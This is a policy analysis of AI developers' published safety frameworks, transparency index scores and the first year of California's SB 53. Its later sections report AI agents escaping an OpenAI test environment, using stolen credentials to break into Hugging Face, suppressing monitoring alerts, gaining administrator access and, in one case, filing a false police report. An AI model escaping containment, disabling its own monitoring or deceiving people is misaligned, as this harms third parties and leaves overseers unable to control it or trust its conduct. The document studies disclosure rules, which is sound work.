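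Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the developer had announced. Krippendorff's alpha for the announcement judgement was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. This affects only the strict rate, so the lenient rate of 30 percent is more reliable than the strict rate of 64 percent. The strict rate is probably not far off, though, since on the sample it was 52 and 55 percent using the two models' codes and 58 percent using Zhu's.

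Using Claude raises another problem because 165 of the 392 changes come from revisions by its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's strict rate was 62 percent, compared with 66 percent for the other developers combined, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A second human coder would make the findings much more convincing, and Zhu has released the materials so that others can try this.

### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

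Frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a much wider range of information about companies' main models, from their training data to their users. It scores companies on 100 items, with one point for each item disclosed.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted reports | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | Not requested | 37 |
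| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 |

The index itself caused much of the rise in 2024. For the first edition, the researchers searched for information that was already public. For the second, they asked companies to write reports, which they had no legal power to require, and published what they received. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), information that companies released for the first time added 14.2 points to the average, about two thirds of the increase.

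The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, partly because the index changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology developed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, replaced 55 with new ones, and made some stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but it now has to list the ones it specifically optimised the model for in the last stage of training.

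The 2025 edition also changed the sample by adding xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all of which scored below the average. Half as many companies submitted reports as before, and the researchers had to search for public information about the rest.

These changes can't explain all of the decline. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years, and their scores still fell by 2, 6, 14 and 29 points respectively. Tougher questions may account for some of that. But AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did disclose less in 2025, leaving out how much computing power and energy it had used for training, which it had revealed in 2024.

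The scores also reflect how much effort companies put into the index. After seeing their initial scores for 2025, companies clarified or added information and gained almost 10 points on average. Some of the difference between two companies' scores may therefore come from how thoroughly each responded to the researchers.

A company's customers may also affect how much it discloses. The top three companies, IBM (which scored 95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand information that consumers don't ask for. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, a published ranking can discourage complete silence without making the largest developers open.

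### Training data under AB 2013

Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about in 2025. The index awards up to 34 points for information about the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Companies earned 9.2 points on average, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned 3 at most. At least one company earned all 34, so such disclosure is possible, though perhaps easier for a company that isn't racing to build the most capable model.

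Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of where their training data came from and whether that data includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The three gaps that Shen and colleagues identified in such policies make it hard to tell whether the law is working.

AB 2013 has a specification gap because it requires developers only to describe their training data. Shen and colleagues distinguish such a description from access to the data. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book needs a limited form of access, such as a tool for checking whether a particular book is in the data.

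The enforcement gap arises because outsiders can't easily check even a developer's description of its training data. Asking a model about a novel doesn't settle whether the developer trained it on that novel, since a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. If the developer releases samples of its data, researchers can test whether it used them. But they can't readily show that the list is complete, because they would have to know which missing texts to test for. Shen and colleagues think that consumers, data workers or suppliers who know that a summary is wrong may have to push for it to be verified.

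The impact gap depends on whether anyone can use what developers publish. A copyright holder could use a detailed summary of training data as evidence in court, which gives developers a strong reason not to write one. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so a developer facing similar lawsuits probably risks less by publishing a vague summary than a precise one.

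### Documents before and after publication became a duty

California's law on frontier AI also took effect in January 2026, and half of the revisions that Zhu traced date from that year. Adding up Zhu's counts gives this comparison:

| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
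| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Silent on the strict reading, where an account exists | 60% | 67% |

The frameworks gained many more new commitments in 2026, as one would expect if developers were filling in topics the law requires them to cover. However, Meta's revision alone added 57. The other five revisions together added 64, not many more than the six earlier ones did.

Developers' accounts of their revisions did not clearly improve. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published such accounts both before and after the law took effect. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. The law may not require much here, since developers must justify a material change but don't have to list what they changed. A developer could comply by explaining why it wanted more flexibility without saying which commitments it had loosened. Zhu proposes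 requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

The California law's clearest effect is the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. Zhu found that the framework's section on updates follows the wording of the law almost exactly. The framework also has an itemised changelog, which the law doesn't require. But readers can't check the changelog against the texts, because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three of the four versions it covers.

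The Future of Life Institute similarly reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Over time, it says, all except xAI also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous thresholds.

The law may have contributed to this retreat, because it lets the state fine developers for breaking their own promises. But the models had also become more capable, which made a pledge to pause more likely to hold developers back, and some companies said their decision depended on what competitors did. Unlike the natural experiments on mines or water suppliers, the comparison has no control group of similar developers outside the law. It would also miss any changes that developers made in 2025 because they expected the law.

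### Why a better document may not mean safer conduct

A developer can publish a strong framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. An earlier draft of that framework had also included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds. The final version, published in August, omitted the capability thresholds. Someone who scored only the final version would mark xAI down for vagueness but would not see that Grok 4 had already exceeded thresholds in the earlier draft.

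A developer's score could also fall even though its testing stayed the same or improved. A cautious developer may test its models thoroughly but write very little about it, especially if its lawyers worry about fines for broken promises.

The Future of Life Institute measures developers' conduct somewhat more directly by including their models' results on outside safety benchmarks. But a good result doesn't show that a developer ran the tests it had promised, delayed a release when a test went badly, or protected the model from theft. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports on these matters are truthful.

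## The first year of California's frontier AI law

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a promise in its own safety framework. By November, California was suing the company, but over a different matter and under much older laws. Most of the claims the two sides make about each other are still unproven, so it matters who made each one and which facts OpenAI accepts.

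### A promise with two readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework. That rating requires extra safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

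Those safeguards protect against people who want help with hacking. The framework also calls for safeguards against the model itself, in case it acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put this second set in place before deployment (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the second set of safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the framework's term for the ability to act on its own over long periods. The company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model.

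The two readings differ only for a model with high cyber risk and no long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's defence works only if GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That sounds like autonomy, but a model that works for hours while a programmer steers it may not count. An outsider can't tell without knowing how OpenAI defines long-range autonomy and how the model scored.

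If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had violated its own framework and risked a fine under SB 53. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company violated a commitment with two plausible meanings. OpenAI wrote the commitment itself and published its clarification alongside the disputed model. If developers can resolve ambiguities in their own favour on the day of a release, their frameworks won't restrain them much.

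Still, the group could make a specific accusation without any inside information, because the promise was in the framework and the model's rating was in OpenAI's documents. The group couldn't see the safeguards themselves, which is presumably why it said only that they appeared to be missing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI accepts the basic facts. It announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21 and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown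 vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said this event did not meet SB 53's threshold, though it looks like the kind of event that a law on catastrophic AI risk would require a developer to report.

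That answer is unsurprising, because most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and breaking into an online platform doesn't usually hurt anyone physically. The exception is when a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, which is harder to rule out here. The agents did get past OpenAI's controls, and a security test isn't necessarily designed to provoke deception. But the law also requires that the danger of a catastrophe materially increased, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it had and whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

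A lower threshold would not have brought this attack to light sooner, because SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report most incidents and OpenAI announced the attack within days of learning about it. A broader duty might have helped in the weeks beforehand. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

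Whether OpenAI's staff ignored the signs or missed them matters a great deal for disclosure. If they saw the signs and ignored them, a duty to report such events might have forced somebody to write them down, and an official might have asked about them before July. If they missed the signs, they had nothing to report, and only better monitoring would have helped. A disclosure duty improves monitoring only if it makes the developer look for such signs.

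The attack also revived the February dispute. Later in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal use, and noted that experts had already questioned its compliance with them in February. Journalists could therefore judge the new event against OpenAI's earlier commitment, although the excerpted doubts of outside experts fall far short of proving that OpenAI broke that commitment.

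### OpenAI asks for a tougher law

A month after announcing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the request as the first of its kind from a major developer. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. These changes would address signs of such incidents that developers miss as well as those they ignore.

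The company proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident. It would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition easily, but several other events from 2026 don't:

- California alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access. No third party was involved.
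- OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The controls they got around were OpenAI's own.
- An Anthropic model allegedly submitted a false report to the police in Philadelphia. Anyone can send the police a tip, so the model may not have got past any security controls at all.

OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal controls, so it wasn't ignoring the first two problems. But requiring companies to protect against such behavior is different from requiring them to report it. Under the proposed definition, an agent copying a company's confidential files would be reportable, but an agent that can switch off its own monitoring would not, even though the latter seems more worrying for catastrophic risk.

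OpenAI may have made the request out of self-interest. After such a public attack, it could expect California to revisit the law anyway, and offering a draft early would give it more influence over the changes. New rules would also bind its competitors. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, so all three stood to gain from a clear definition that was not too broad.

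On September 16, without waiting for the legislature, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Its October report about agents that could disable their monitoring is consistent with that policy. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose which incidents to disclose. Reuters also notes that OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

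### The state sues under older laws

California sued OpenAI on November 16, becoming the first state to sue over the cyberattacks. The caption of its complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a civil code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state could still allege a breach of SB 53 as an example of an unlawful business practice.

Part of the state's unfair competition claim is that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies and pressing ahead when its safeguards looked too weak. The state also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections during experiments. A test of how dangerous a model can be may require removing its usual refusals, so this isn't necessarily careless, but it makes the promise of a secure test environment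 much more important.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI published, so the company could in theory lose on it even if all its published safety statements were true. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

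The state wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants each of the two named defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. The total could be well below or far above SB 53's $1 million maximum, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted the 80 times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted 10,000 customers who had each seen a misleading statement, the penalty would be $50 million. A prosecutor might therefore prefer the general law even when SB 53 applies, particularly since a fine under SB 53 wouldn't by itself change how OpenAI runs its tests.

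The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It had subpoenaed the company, in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* and in October according to IBTimes UK. According to the complaint, as reported in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI handed over only a little material that was already public, blog posts that the state considers "self-serving", and a few dozen messages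 with parts blacked out. If that is accurate, even a court-backed subpoena didn't get the state the details it wanted.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The breakouts at Anthropic and Meta support his first point, but they would be a poor defence against the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said. No court has ruled on these issues.

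### How the main facts came out

One way to judge SB 53's first year is to ask how the public learned each important fact, and whether the law required anybody to reveal it:

| What became public in 2026 | How it came out | Did SB 53 require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's High cyber rating | OpenAI published it | Probably |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which announced its role | No, according to the state |
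| Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta | The two companies disclosed them | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's agents that could disable monitoring | OpenAI reported it | Possibly, but only in confidence |
| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | OpenAI told the Attorney General, whose complaint repeated it | Only for cases that met the narrow definition |

The pattern supports critics who think the duty missed what mattered. The only fact SB 53 probably required OpenAI to publish is a rating, which developers had been publishing voluntarily for years. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, is among the critics. He had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, and Pho reports that he considers Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of it a mistake. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, but the gap he points to is real.

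But the table can include only public information, and the incident reports and summaries of internal use that developers send the state are confidential. OpenAI may have told the Office of Emergency Services about its agents' behaviour long before November. If the office read those filings and pressed the company to fix something, the law worked, but the public can't see that it did.

### Who used the published promises

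A more favourable reading of the year is that published promises gave outsiders and prosecutors something to enforce. The Midas Project used the Preparedness Framework in February, journalists returned to it in July, and the state based much of its unfair competition claim on OpenAI's assurances. A company that had promised nothing would have been harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

But it isn't clear that SB 53 led to those promises. OpenAI has had a framework since 2023, and the state's complaint refers to warnings and assurances that go back nearly a decade. States can also sue over such assurances without a disclosure law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's general law on unfair trade practices, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

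Four nonprofits drew on an even wider range of statements in a private suit they prepared the week before California sued. Their case, also under the Unfair Competition Law, was against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quote interviews, blog posts and a Google DeepMind paper in which the companies or their leaders described the danger. They also quote the document Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, in which it warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

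Most of these statements are warnings rather than promises, and quoting them in court may lead companies to give fewer warnings. A chief executive can stop giving candid interviews. Anthropic can't as easily drop its warning to investors, because a company that hides a serious risk when it sells shares can be sued. SB 53 offers weaker protection against companies saying less, because it lets a developer decide how much detail to give.

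### States that had no such law

The remaining explanation is that the attack and the press coverage drove the year's changes and the disclosure duty added little. Other states' responses support this explanation. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the hack. The same month, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither Alabama nor Pennsylvania had a law like SB 53, and Alabama's subpoena came before California's.

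The timing of OpenAI's own changes supports the same conclusion. The technical reports, the more isolated test environments, the disclosure framework and the call for a tougher law all came after July, by which time SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. The company called the attack a "warning shot", and it is hard to think of an SB 53 filing that could have had a similar effect.

I don't think this makes the promises irrelevant, because the two explanations are compatible. In February, when there had been no disaster, OpenAI answered the accusation by interpreting the wording of its promise. After the disaster in July, that promise became a reason to doubt the company. The investigations would probably have happened without any published framework, but it would have been much harder to accuse OpenAI of misleading people.

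California was also the first state to sue over the attacks. That may not count in the law's favour, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and the state's Justice Department is far larger than Alabama's. Nothing in the suit's caption indicates that SB 53 was the reason.

### Evidence that could separate the readings

The state's confidential files would be the most useful evidence. If OpenAI's summaries from the first half of 2026 warned that agents might escape its test environments, the duty captured the important risk, and the failure lies with whoever read the warning and did nothing. If the summaries described the environments as secure, the duty produced false reassurance. The state's yearly summaries are unlikely to show which happened, because they will omit names and need not cover internal use.

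California's lawsuit could make some of OpenAI's internal records public. The most useful would be records from before July that show whether anyone at the company delayed a test or added a safeguard because the framework required it. If the state wins because OpenAI's assurances were misleading, the judgment will show that published promises have value, and the court may identify which of them SB 53 required. A win only on public nuisance would not depend on those promises.

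Counts of incidents will be tempting evidence and should be treated with suspicion. The number that developers disclose depends on more than how often they lose control:

disclosed incidents = incidents that occurred × share noticed × share of those disclosed

Suppose developers lose control of their agents 100 times in a year, notice 40 percent of the cases and disclose a quarter of those. The public hears of 10. The next year they again lose control 100 times, but they notice 80 percent of the cases and disclose half of those. The public now hears of 40, so the models seem four times as dangerous, even though the only change is that developers notice and disclose more.

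One year in one state can't separate these effects. SB 53 covers every large developer that operates in California, so there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with. Comparing California with Alabama shows how prosecutors differ, not how developers do. California is also an unusual place to test a law like this. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California officials therefore have more expertise to draw on than officials elsewhere, and would lose more if they drove the companies away.

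The New York and Illinois laws won't solve the problem, because they cover mostly the same developers, but an amendment to SB 53 might. If California adopted OpenAI's definition, developers would have to report attacks on third parties but not agents that tamper with the developer's own systems. Researchers could then compare the two kinds of incident before and after the change. Suppose disclosures of attacks on third parties rose from 10 a year to 30, while disclosures of internal tampering rose from 10 to 15. The difference-in-differences estimate would be that the new duty produced 15 extra disclosures a year, assuming both kinds would otherwise have risen by the same amount. The comparison might still be unreliable, because a developer could avoid a report by describing a borderline attack as an internal matter.
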